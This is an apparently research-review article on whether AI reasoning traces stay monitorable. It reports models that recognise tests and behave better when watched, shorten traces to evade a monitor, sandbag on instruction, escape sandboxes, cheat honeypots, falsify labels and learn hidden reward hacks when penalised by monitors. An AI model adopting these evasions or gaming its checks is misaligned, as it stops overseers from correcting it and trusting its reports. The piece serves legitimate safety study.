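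Agents, which act through software tools, have more clues about whether they are being tested. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. OpenAI checked for this when it simulated Astra working on tasks that OpenAI employees had given to earlier models. It showed another model the real record of a task next to the simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. That model picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect imitation.

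How often a model's reasoning trace mentions a test depends heavily on which test the model is given. In OpenAI's simulation, 9.6% of Astra's traces mentioned one, compared with 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 0.76% of the traces in the original records. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such mentions in 41.1% of Astra's runs on tests of deception and sabotage, and in 50.6% at the maximum reasoning setting. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

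None of these percentages shows whether recognising a test changed what the model did. To find that out, researchers have to vary the information the model is given and compare how it behaves.

### Turning test awareness up and down

QwQ-32B, one of the three open models in Abdelnabi and Salem's study, carried out the request in 16.4% of cases where its trace mentioned testing and 38.8% of cases where it didn't. This difference doesn't show that suspicion made the model refuse, because a very harmful request may raise suspicion and separately lead to a refusal.

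Abdelnabi and Salem therefore changed the awareness directly. A second model marked passages in which the first wrote about being tested, and passages in which it just worked on the request. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell the two kinds apart. On new passages it was right 93% to 95% of the time. The probe also supplies a direction *m* that corresponds to writing about tests. They found the 800 rows of the model's weights that pointed most nearly in this direction and shifted each row *w*:

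$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \alpha\, m$$

A positive α makes the model mention being tested more often, and a negative α less often. The table shows the number of traces in which it did so, on requests that were not used to train the probe.

| Model | Edited to lower awareness | Unedited | Edited to raise awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.8% | 17.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.2% | 22.9% | 44.7% |
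| Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 27.9% |

On these requests, and on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the edits made no significant difference to whether the models complied. On tasks that called for tools, the edits did affect compliance, but not consistently. When a task was clearly hypothetical, raising awareness led the models to carry out more harmful requests. When the data looked real, raising awareness had the same effect on some models, while lowering it doubled the number of harmful tasks that Qwen3 carried out. Some of Qwen3's refusals may therefore have depended on treating the request as a test.

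The method has the advantage of keeping the prompt's wording constant, but shifting 800 rows of weights may change more than test awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem also allowed edits up to five times as strong for lowering awareness as for raising it, so side effects could explain part of Qwen3's result.

### One added sentence

A simpler method is to add a line to the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a honeypot, an exercise with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." For Claude Fable 5.2, this line cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the share fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

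This experiment took a few days and covered only one exercise. peralice chose the line because it had looked the most telling in earlier tests, so other wordings might have a smaller effect. On the other hand, Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line. If so, its cheating rate when it suspects nothing would be higher than 34%.

The result also casts doubt on Fable 5.2's good record on a wider set of honeypots, where it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. When peralice tried an ordinary programming task that happened to have flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 exploited them. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

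Treating a situation as a test can also make a model behave worse. Google DeepMind's *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found effects in both directions. In some runs, the model's reasoning included "this is a test of my deception capabilities that I should pass", and the model acted less safely as a result.

OpenAI's system card describes an exercise AISI built for Astra, which shows how hard such cases are to interpret. Astra had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked simulated outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. In its traces, Astra often said the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes pointed out real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes it is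 in a simulation, the 60 runs are much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions, so a model that misbehaves only in what it believes are simulations could still do real damage.

### Telling a model about its monitor

According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's December 2026 report found that models sometimes behave differently when a monitor is present. In one pre-release test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its trace that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. This shows that Argon was taking its readers into account, but not what it would have done without them.

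OpenAI compared Astra's behavior with and without a warning that it was being monitored, using a honeypot in which one server was a permitted target and another was off limits. Astra rarely attacked the forbidden server on its own, so OpenAI instructed it to and counted how many successful attacks a monitor caught. A monitor that read only the reasoning trace caught every attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When a message told Astra that this monitor was watching, Astra wrote much shorter traces and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings had no trace. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack.

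OpenAI describes this as a propensity to evade, because nobody had told Astra to hide anything. That reading is plausible but uncertain, because the message also told Astra what the monitor couldn't see, and OpenAI had already ordered it to attack something off limits. Astra may have treated concealment as an implied part of the task. The experiment is good evidence that information about a monitor can make a trace less useful, but weaker evidence about what Astra would do if it misbehaved without instructions.

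A different test found no such effect. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor checked for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning traces for questions that Astra normally got right but now got wrong. It caught about as many cases whether or not the prompt included a sentence telling Astra that its reasoning was monitored. That sentence gave less detail about the monitor than the honeypot message did, which might explain the different results, though the tasks also differed in many other ways.

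### Shaping a trace on instruction

Controllability is a model's ability to shape its trace when asked. OpenAI measures it with CoT-Control, more than 13,000 tasks that each pair an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction. A low score is reassuring, since a model that can't avoid capital letters in its reasoning probably can't keep evidence of misbehaviour out of it either.

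Models used to be very bad at controlling their reasoning traces. According to the news site Greverse, Claude Sonnet 4.5 controlled only 2.7% of its traces in the original study, compared with 61.9% of its final outputs. When the researchers told some models that they were being monitored, controllability rose by at most four percentage points.

Astra controls its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Longer traces are harder to control, so OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one physics problem, the models had to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. Astra complied from the first word, while GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to obey and did not comply. All three models got the right answer.

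In AISI's own version of the test, Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. These figures are higher than OpenAI's, but the two tests differ, and both showed a large increase. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI also found that recent models still struggle to leave out specified content when a trace runs to tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems while it worked on software. The problems were hard enough to require between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved many of them, but a monitor that could see its traces and actions always detected the secret work. Astra can control the style and some of the content of its trace, but it apparently can't hide a long piece of reasoning that it has to write down.

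### Ability and inclination

Controllability tests measure what a model can do when asked, which may be very different from what it tends to do. In the sandbagging experiment, Astra's traces still revealed its sandbagging when the prompt only mentioned the monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had sandbagged, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Astra had an ability to evade the monitor that Sol lacked, but in this test it used that ability only when explicitly told to.

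AISI's sandbox tests need the same careful interpretation. AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their traces. According to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards refused in 64% of runs in the weakest sandbox. Of its remaining attempts, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models; those escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These percentages don't measure how often Mythos 5.2 would try to escape if nobody asked it to.

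Developers' statements about other models also mix ability and inclination. On ability, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and completing covert side tasks, and calls this "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor. On inclination, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of internal use found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight. This is somewhat reassuring, but monitoring would also find little if the model were good at evading it.

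Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's description of Gemini 4 Argon's traces as "free of spontaneous obfuscation". This too concerns what the model is inclined to do, and leaves open whether it could obscure its reasoning if told to.

### Good behaviour in front of an audience

People also behave differently, and often better, when someone is watching. Drivers slow down for a speed camera, and people who expect to justify a decision sometimes think harder about it. The improvement is real while it lasts, but it would be a mistake to estimate how fast people generally drive from the camera's readings.

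A small calculation shows how little a good test result may be worth. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that a model behaves well everywhere and a 20% chance that it does so only when it recognises a test. The first kind of model passes 99% of the time, and the second kind, which usually recognises the test, passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model behaves well everywhere is

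$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.99}{0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.81$$

The evaluator has learned almost nothing from the pass. If the test were realistic enough that the second kind of model passed only half the time, a pass would raise the figure to 89%.

Apollo Research reasoned similarly about Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo didn't treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because mentions of being evaluated were so frequent in its traces and the testing period was short.

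Researchers can sometimes check whether awareness explains an improvement. In the simulation of employees' tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, or 53% less often for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model's trace mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. The improvement therefore can't be explained by awareness that Astra wrote down, but it could still come from awareness that Astra left out of its traces, and Astra leaves out more than Sol does.

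Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test but doesn't write this down. According to cheema, this method detected Mythos 5.2 treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema notes, Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

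## What rewarding or penalising the trace teaches a model

Developers can also use a monitor's verdicts in training. They can penalise a model whenever the monitor catches it cheating on its exercises, in the hope that it will stop cheating.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The simplest version adds one term to the reward:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda M$$

*R*<sub>task</sub> is the score for the answer. *M* is the monitor's suspicion score for the trace, from 0 (innocent) to 1 (cheating), and λ is the weight of the penalty.

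*M* measures what the monitor detects, which can differ from what the model did. When the monitor gives a trace 0, there is no penalty and the model receives the full task score, however it got the answer. So training favours any behaviour that scores well on the task and that the monitor doesn't flag, whether it is honest work or undetected cheating.

OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that strong training pressure on a model's reasoning trace produced hidden misbehaviour. The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) treats this result as evidence of how dangerous such training can be.

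### A worked example

Suppose a model is learning to write programs, and a flaw in the tests lets it pass without solving the problem. At first, 20% of its attempts are honest, 75% exploit the flaw openly in the trace, and 5% exploit it with no mention in the trace. Honest attempts pass half the time, and exploits always pass. Each pass adds one point to the reward. The monitor flags every open exploit and nothing else, and each flag subtracts one point. The average rewards are then 0.5 for honest attempts, 0 for open exploits and 1 for unmentioned exploits.

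To keep the arithmetic simple, let each training step multiply the probability *p* of each behaviour by *e* to the power of its reward *r*, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, e^{r_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{r_j}}$$

The first step multiplies the honest share by 1.65, the stated hacks by 1 and the unstated hacks by 2.72. The results are 0.330, 0.750 and 0.136, which sum to 1.216. Dividing each by that total gives new shares of 27%, 62% and 11%.

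| Step | Honest | Stated hacks | Unstated hacks | All hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% | 5% | 80% |
| 1 | 27% | 62% | 11% | 73% |
| 2 | 33% | 45% | 22% | 67% |
| 3 | 34% | 28% | 38% | 66% |
| 5 | 23% | 7% | 70% | 77% |
| 10 | 3% | under 1% | 97% | 97% |

Honest attempts are at first four times as common as unstated hacks, but by the third step they are less common than those hacks. Total hacking declines until then, so the penalty seems to be working. Total hacking then rises well above its starting level.

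A heavier penalty wouldn't help. It would make stated hacks even less rewarding, but unstated hacks would still earn 1 and honest attempts 0.5, so every step would still multiply the ratio between them by *e*<sup>0.5</sup>. Making unstated hacks rarer at the start would only buy time. If they began at one in a million, they would overtake honest attempts at about the 25th step. (A real model has to produce a behaviour at least once before training can reinforce it, so a behaviour that rare might never get going.)

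The example uses invented numbers to illustrate the logic, and real training is far messier than this rule. It still shows that obfuscation requires no plan to deceive anyone, since unstated hacks become more common only because they earn more reward.

### Repairing the task

Suppose the developer fixes the tests so that hacks earn nothing. Honest attempts still average 0.5, unstated hacks earn 0 and stated hacks earn −1. In the first step, unstated hacks rise to about 8% of attempts because the penalty reduces stated hacks so quickly, but they then disappear. After three steps, 91% of attempts are honest, and after ten nearly all are. The monitor still misses unstated hacks, but the model no longer earns any reward for them.

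Fixing the tests accounts for most of the improvement in honesty. With the tests fixed and no penalty, 97% of attempts would be honest after ten steps.

Max Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) classify a reward for the trace as aligned with the reward for the answer, orthogonal to it or in conflict with it. In the repaired exercise the two rewards are aligned, since both discourage hacking. In the flawed exercise they conflict, because the reward for the answer is highest when the model hacks, while the reward for the trace falls when the model reasons about a hack. As Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, conflicting rewards can preserve unwanted behaviour while suppressing discussion of it.

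An orthogonal reward encourages something that doesn't affect the answer's score, such as a particular layout. DeepSeek's reward for sticking to one language is close to orthogonal, but not fully, because it slightly lowered performance.

The classification describes the two rewards together, since the same penalty was in conflict before the repair and aligned after it. This makes it awkward to apply, because a training run can mix sound exercises with flawed ones. A developer who knew which exercises were flawed could fix them. Developers are most tempted to use penalties from a monitor when they don't know where the flaws are, but then they can't be sure that the rewards are aligned.

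### Experiments on open models

OpenAI's result came from closed systems, so outsiders couldn't examine it. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) reproduces it on open models in two honeypots. One is a set of basic programming problems that the model could solve honestly. The other, Largest Island, rewards only hacking. In both, models trained on a task reward combined with a monitor's reward learned to write harmless-looking traces while continuing to misbehave. The programming result is more troubling because those models could have earned reward honestly.

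Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, still caught a high share of the hacks after the trace monitor had been fooled. The network still held information that no longer showed in the text. This suggests that developers could check the model's internal activity when the trace stops being informative, though a useful probe must also avoid flagging honest work.

Probing a model's internal activity may work only as long as the probe's scores aren't used in the reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding exercises in which it could overwrite the tests. The model wrote no reasoning trace, so their monitors assessed its answers or the internal activity behind them. When they penalised the model using a probe's scores, it first learned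 hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Later its internal activity also changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have before training.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *HACKTRACE*, where they also penalised a model according to a monitor of its internal activity. With a strong penalty, the share of hacks among passing solutions fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The monitor stayed accurate as the model changed, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions.

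One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor on 133,009 attempts by the same kind of model at the same kind of task. Another is that they trained it to detect attempted hacks, including failed ones. For example, an agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another has attempted a hack without success. Monitors trained only on successful hacks were poor at recognising such failures, and sometimes ranked them as less suspicious than honest work. Their result is good evidence that a penalty can work when developers know in some detail what they are trying to stop. It's weaker evidence about traces, because their monitor didn't score them.

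Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) penalised traces in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They gave a model programming problems with two visible tests and used a third, hidden test to tell general solutions from hacks written to fit the visible ones. Hacking fell for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then the traces no longer showed the hacks, and hacking returned. Hacking also falls and then returns in the worked example, but this doesn't prove that the cause was the same.

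They also used hard mathematics problems with a grader that accepted any negative number, and a task of translating theorems into the proof language Lean with a grader that checked only whether the result compiled. On both, the penalty slowed the spread of hacking but did not prevent it, and the monitor ended up less accurate than in training without a penalty. Even without the penalty, when only the answer was scored, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied this problem separately in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

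These were small models, and the monitor was no more capable than the model it checked. To make sure the model would find the hacks, Anwar and colleagues had also shown it examples of hacking before the programming exercise and hinted at the flaw in the mathematics one. A stronger monitor might have stayed reliable for longer. The damage may also be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that training against a monitor obscured a model's traces, but further training made the model easier to monitor again.

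### What a monitor score near zero shows

In the worked example, the share of attempts the monitor flags falls at every step, from 75% to under 1%. A developer who looked only at that number would think the problem was solved, even though 97% of attempts were hacks.

Zhou and Tao found the same ambiguity in real training runs. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, had to write short programs that passed one visible test, and the usual hack was to write the test's expected answer directly into the program. Because a model can settle on that hack before doing any reasoning, they penalised traces in which it had settled early on its final answer, measured at either five points in the trace or one. They also tried a probe as a monitor. For each monitor, they did three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, then used hidden tests to count the hacks in 128 attempts from each run.

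| Monitor used as a penalty | Its typical score at the end | Attempts that were hacks, by run |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% |
| Early settling, five points | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early settling, one point | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |
| Probe | nearly 0 | 95%, 97%, 96% |

In the six runs with a penalty for settling early, the median score was exactly zero, while the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. The average score was no better a guide to the amount of hacking. Among the three runs with a single measuring point, the one with the most hacking had the lowest average score.

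A reading of zero could mean that the model had mostly stopped hacking, or that it now settled on the hack later. The penalty was also unusually easy to escape, because it applied only to attempts that settled earlier than the average for the same problem. If every attempt settled late, none was penalised. Three runs per monitor are too few to show how often training goes wrong, but they do show that the same reading can accompany very different behaviour.

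The probe failed because the training software read it at a different point from where Zhou and Tao had checked it. It had worked reasonably well at the end of the model's code, but the software read it after an added question and answer about honesty. There its score was practically zero from the first recorded step, so those runs had almost no penalty. The low score resulted from this fault and was not a good sign about the model.

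Checking a monitor carefully before training doesn't solve this. All three of Zhou and Tao's monitors passed the same test before training. Wong and colleagues likewise found that several language models did about equally well as judges on a fixed set of examples but differed once training began. The more capable ones usually lost less accuracy.

Adding a second monitor gives only limited extra protection. In three runs where the model learned to evade one monitor, that monitor's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other monitors, which had played no part in the training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same attempts, so they evidently shared some of the first monitor's weaknesses.

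A trace that looks thorough may still be untrustworthy. Anwar and colleagues had a language model rate traces from 0 to 4 on how completely they explained the answer. On the mathematics problems, adding the monitor's penalty raised the average rating from 2.1 to 3.3, even as the monitor became worse at telling hacks from real solutions. The traces were almost perfectly readable with or without the penalty.

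The better evidence comes from checking what the model did with a test that played no part in the reward. Zhou and Tao had hidden tests for this. For many real tasks, no such test exists, or an expert needs hours to apply it. But developers don't need to check every attempt. Carefully examining about a hundred would have been enough to tell 9% from 94%.

### How hard to push

If strong pressure teaches a model to hide things, gentle pressure might seem like a safe compromise. Wong and colleagues' results show why it often isn't. In their coding exercise, a program earned 0.5 points for running and 3 for passing the tests, and the usual penalty was 3. Honest attempts passed about 35% of the time. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the average rewards are:

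$$\text{hack: } 0.5 + 3 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

$$\text{honest: } 0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

The last term for honest attempts is the average penalty from false alarms. Honest attempts earn more reward here, so training should favour them. With half the penalty, a hack would average 2.15 and an honest attempt 1.40, so the model would get more reward by hacking and accepting the penalty when caught. Roughly the same thing happened with real monitors, where models under light penalties hacked without trying to evade the monitor.

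Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but caused other problems. When the monitor's output dominated the reward, models had more to gain from changing the monitor's input. When the penalty had double weight and rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

A monitor's effect depends on what kind of mistakes it makes, as well as how many. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors, and even one that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. The worked example shows why random errors do less harm. Its monitor starts out catching 75 of every 80 hacks, or 94%, with no false alarms, but all the misses fall on one kind of hack, which therefore earns the full reward. If the misses were random, every hack would earn about 0.06 on average, far less than honest work, and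 hacking would die out.

Light pressure has helped in some cases where the model had a good alternative to hacking. The lightest method Wong and colleagues tried was to drop flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. In one exercise, a model answered medical questions from patients who suggested their own diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model earned 1 point for the right diagnosis and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. An ordinary penalty from a probe did not reduce the flattery. Dropping flagged attempts, combined with a more sensitive probe and easier questions, cut it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model that had never been rewarded for flattery, and lowered performance by about one point.

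In another exercise, the model wrote short biographies and could get more reward by inventing facts than by stating correct ones. The same changes reduced invention by only 9 points. The difference in rewards may not fully explain this, because the probe also caught only about 30% of the inventions that appeared during training. A more capable language model, used as a judge with a lower threshold for flagging, did suppress the inventions.

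Making honest work easier can reduce hacking even without a monitor. All ten unmonitored runs on the hardest coding problems ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on an easier set. In the worked example, raising the success rate of honest attempts from 50% to 90% would mean that unstated hacks overtake them at the fourteenth step instead of the third.

A lighter penalty is not always safer. Zhou and Tao cite earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which honest behaviour emerged when the penalty was stronger and training also kept the model closer to its starting point. Zhou and Tao's own runs applied that restraint only weakly, which may be one reason so many went badly.

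Researchers also disagree about whether to train on traces. The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. It also quotes a reply from Neel Nanda, one of Wong's co-authors, that all training optimises for an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already train answers this way, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept that but forbid it for a model's internals. The post leans towards using some stand-ins in training and reserving others for evaluation.

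Nanda is right that the difference is one of degree, but developers can often check an answer in some other way, and may have no comparable view of the reasoning if they lose the trace. Korbak and colleagues would still accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in a model's alignment. A developer who wants to make that trade needs evidence, independent of the monitor used in training, that alignment has improved.

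## How training on answers alone changes the trace

A developer who doesn't want to teach a model to hide things can base the reward on the answer alone. In the earlier worked example, this means dropping the monitor's penalty. Stated and unstated hacks then earn the same reward, so each training step multiplies both by the same factor, and stated hacks stay 15 times as common as unstated ones. After ten steps, 94% of attempts are stated hacks and 6% are unstated. The model cheats almost every time, but a monitor that reads the traces would catch most of the cheating.

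However, scoring only the answer preserves the proportion of hacks that the model initially mentions in its trace. If it starts by mentioning one in a hundred, this scoring doesn't train it to mention more. The proportion can still change in real training, where several other things connect the trace to the reward.

### How pressure reaches an unscored trace

The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so what a model learns to do in one can carry over to the other. For example, if training penalises answers that comment on a user's politics, the model may also stop mentioning the user's politics in its trace, even when they influenced the answer.

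Human raters can influence traces too. Companies often train a reward model on people's ratings to predict how much they will like an answer. If the raters also see traces, they may mark down a good answer because of something in its trace. The reward model then gives similar answers lower scores, and the traces that lead to those answers become less common, even though the reward model never reads a trace. Korbak and colleagues point out this effect but don't measure it. It may well be weak, since an answer often shows little of what was in its trace.

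Developers also apply pressure when they read traces and repair the exercises. Suppose a set of exercises has 100 flaws, and the model's traces describe how it exploits 50 of them. After each training run, developers fix 80% of the flaws that the traces describe and 10% of the rest. After two rounds, 2 described flaws and about 40 undescribed ones remain. The exercises now have fewer than half their original flaws, but the traces describe fewer than 5% of those that remain.

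### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

Even without these routes, a flaw in how the answers are scored may not appear in the trace. Yan and Hewitt tested this with three open models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano. For each of three tasks, they wrote a true reward that matched the request and a misspecified reward that favoured something else. They trained separate copies of each model on the two rewards, using the same prompts, and never scored the traces.

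| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the misspecified reward favoured | Hacks after training on the true reward | Hacks after training on the misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judging | Fair scores for two answers that people liked equally | A score of 0.9 for the answer from Google's Gemini | 0% | 98% |
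| Coding | A program that passes all ten tests | A program that passes some tests and fails others | 14% | 62% |

The percentages are averages across the three models. A monitor read each prompt and trace to judge whether the model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the hacks. Its average g-mean squared was 0.13, worse than flagging at random.

On the length task, some answers were three times the word limit even though their traces discussed how to stay within it. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models reason mainly about what the prompt says, while training changes what they do in the answer. This fits the argument about ratios. Before training, few traces would have mentioned favouring Gemini, and mentioning it never earned extra reward. The hacks also take little planning, since a model can exceed a word limit just by continuing to write. In some coding runs, the traces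 shrank to phrases like "Output code".

The traces could still influence the answers. When Yan and Hewitt gave the length traces to the original, untrained models and had them write the answers, those models exceeded the limit about 90% of the time. Many of the traces listed so many topics that a long answer followed naturally. A trace can therefore help produce a hack without looking suspicious.

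A more capable monitor caught more hacks on length and coding, but not on judging, where the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer. Removing the word limit from the prompt barely changed the average score (0.19 without the limit, 0.21 with it), so the problem doesn't depend on a direct conflict between the prompt and the reward.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, found a similar pattern without extra training. They gave seven models an irrelevant detail that could sway their answers, such as a remark about an airline's labour practices. The detail came either as a casual aside or with an instruction to act on it and conceal having done so. With the instruction, a monitor detected 60% to 94% of the changed answers, because the models discussed the instruction in their traces. Detection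 was 41 to 46 percentage points lower with the aside on two of the four task types. On one task type, detection rose from 12% to 51% when a model had to work through several facts to see how the detail applied.

### Reward description training

If models mostly discuss what is in their prompts, a developer could describe the real reward there. Yan and Hewitt's method, reward description training, does this without requiring the developer to know what is wrong with the reward.

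The developer first trains the model on the flawed reward as usual. Every ten steps, the developer saves the model's answers to 50 separate questions, along with their rewards. Another model uses the five questions on which rewards varied most to write eight guesses about what earns a high reward. The developer adds each guess to the original model's prompt and keeps the one that raises that model's reward most. For one model on the length task, the chosen guess was "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit."

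Training then restarts from the original model. Half of the attempts at each question include the description in the prompt, and their traces tend to discuss it. The update treats every attempt as a response to the ordinary prompt, so the model learns to bring up the reward without seeing the description. The other half omit the description to provide a comparison, because if nearly every trace mentioned the reward, mentioning it would bring no advantage.

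The monitor now flagged 85% of the hacks, up from 18%, and its average score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. Another version of the score, which measures whether the monitor can identify which reward the model trained on, rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Some coding traces included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution".

The models still hacked in 79% of attempts, down from 87%, so the method mostly makes hacking visible without stopping it. The method also caused false alarms. On the judging task, the description of the true reward included advice to aim for a tie regardless of quality, and the monitor flagged traces that followed this advice, even though a tie was the right answer.

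A developer with an accurate description of the flaw, such as that the reward favours Gemini "regardless of response quality", may find it simpler to fix the reward. The extra training makes more sense when a flaw is hard to repair. Each task here had one flaw that affected every question, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a mixture of thousands of exercises with different flaws.

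### Rationalising a broken rule

A developer who finds that a trained model has become reckless may add a rule to its prompt telling it to be careful. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied how such conflicts between training and later instructions affect the trace. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to comply with harmful requests, to prefer risky or safe options, or to prefer immediate or delayed payoffs. They then gave each version written principles that required the opposite.

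With more training, the models followed the principles less often but increasingly argued that their choices followed them. In one trace, a model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would make people angry and so help to combat racism. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, psychologists' term for reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to reach.

Motivated reasoning is a separate problem from unfaithfulness. A trace could accurately record how a model reached its answer and still mislead a monitor, because the reasoning itself was biased.

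Howe and Carroll used the original Llama 3 8B as a monitor to judge whether each answer followed the principles. As training continued, it increasingly flagged a violation when given the answer alone but approved the same answer when also given the trace. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases, but companies often use small monitors to save time and money. One cheap precaution would be to run the small monitor both with and without the trace, and to send cases where its verdicts differ to a larger one.

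These results come from one small model and a single training run for each version. The main prompt also asked the model to say what it thought the right response was before going through the principles, which encourages it to defend its first choice. When the prompt simply told models to follow the principles, they complied more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training. Only Howe and Carroll's prompts made the models discuss the rules one by one, which may also explain why their traces contain arguments against the rules while Yan and Hewitt's mostly continue as if nothing were wrong.

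A model's internal activity may reveal motivated reasoning that a monitor misses. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) tested probes on models whose traces justified a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Probes applied before the model wrote its trace did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small monitor that read the whole trace. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better than the monitor.

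### Three ways to shorten a trace

Limits on length fall somewhere between scoring the answer and scoring the trace, because they affect how much a model writes without rewarding any particular content. Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared three methods on three small open models, training them on mathematics problems. ThinkPrune is the fixed cut-off described earlier. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises responses for being longer or shorter. The group length penalty (GLP) compares each response's length *n* with the shortest and longest responses to the same question:

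$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

If three correct responses have 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens, their length scores are +0.5, 0 and −0.5. Training multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. Wrong responses can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short.

With three targets for L1, this made five versions of each model, or 15 in total. Faithfulness, measured by simulatability gain, fell in 11 of them. In 8 of those 11, more than half of the drop came from the model's answers becoming less consistent. In the other 3, the traces may account for more of the drop.

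ThinkPrune did not measurably reduce faithfulness in two of the three models. Qwen3-8B also maintained its faithfulness under L1's shortest target, and under GLP its traces became 65% shorter while its faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. Across all 15 versions, changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

The traces mostly remained monitorable. In tests of whether a model adjusts its answer to suit the user, g-mean squared never fell by more than 0.08, even when traces were 70% shorter. The exception was medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. On those questions, L1's shortest target lowered the score by more than 0.2 in all three models.

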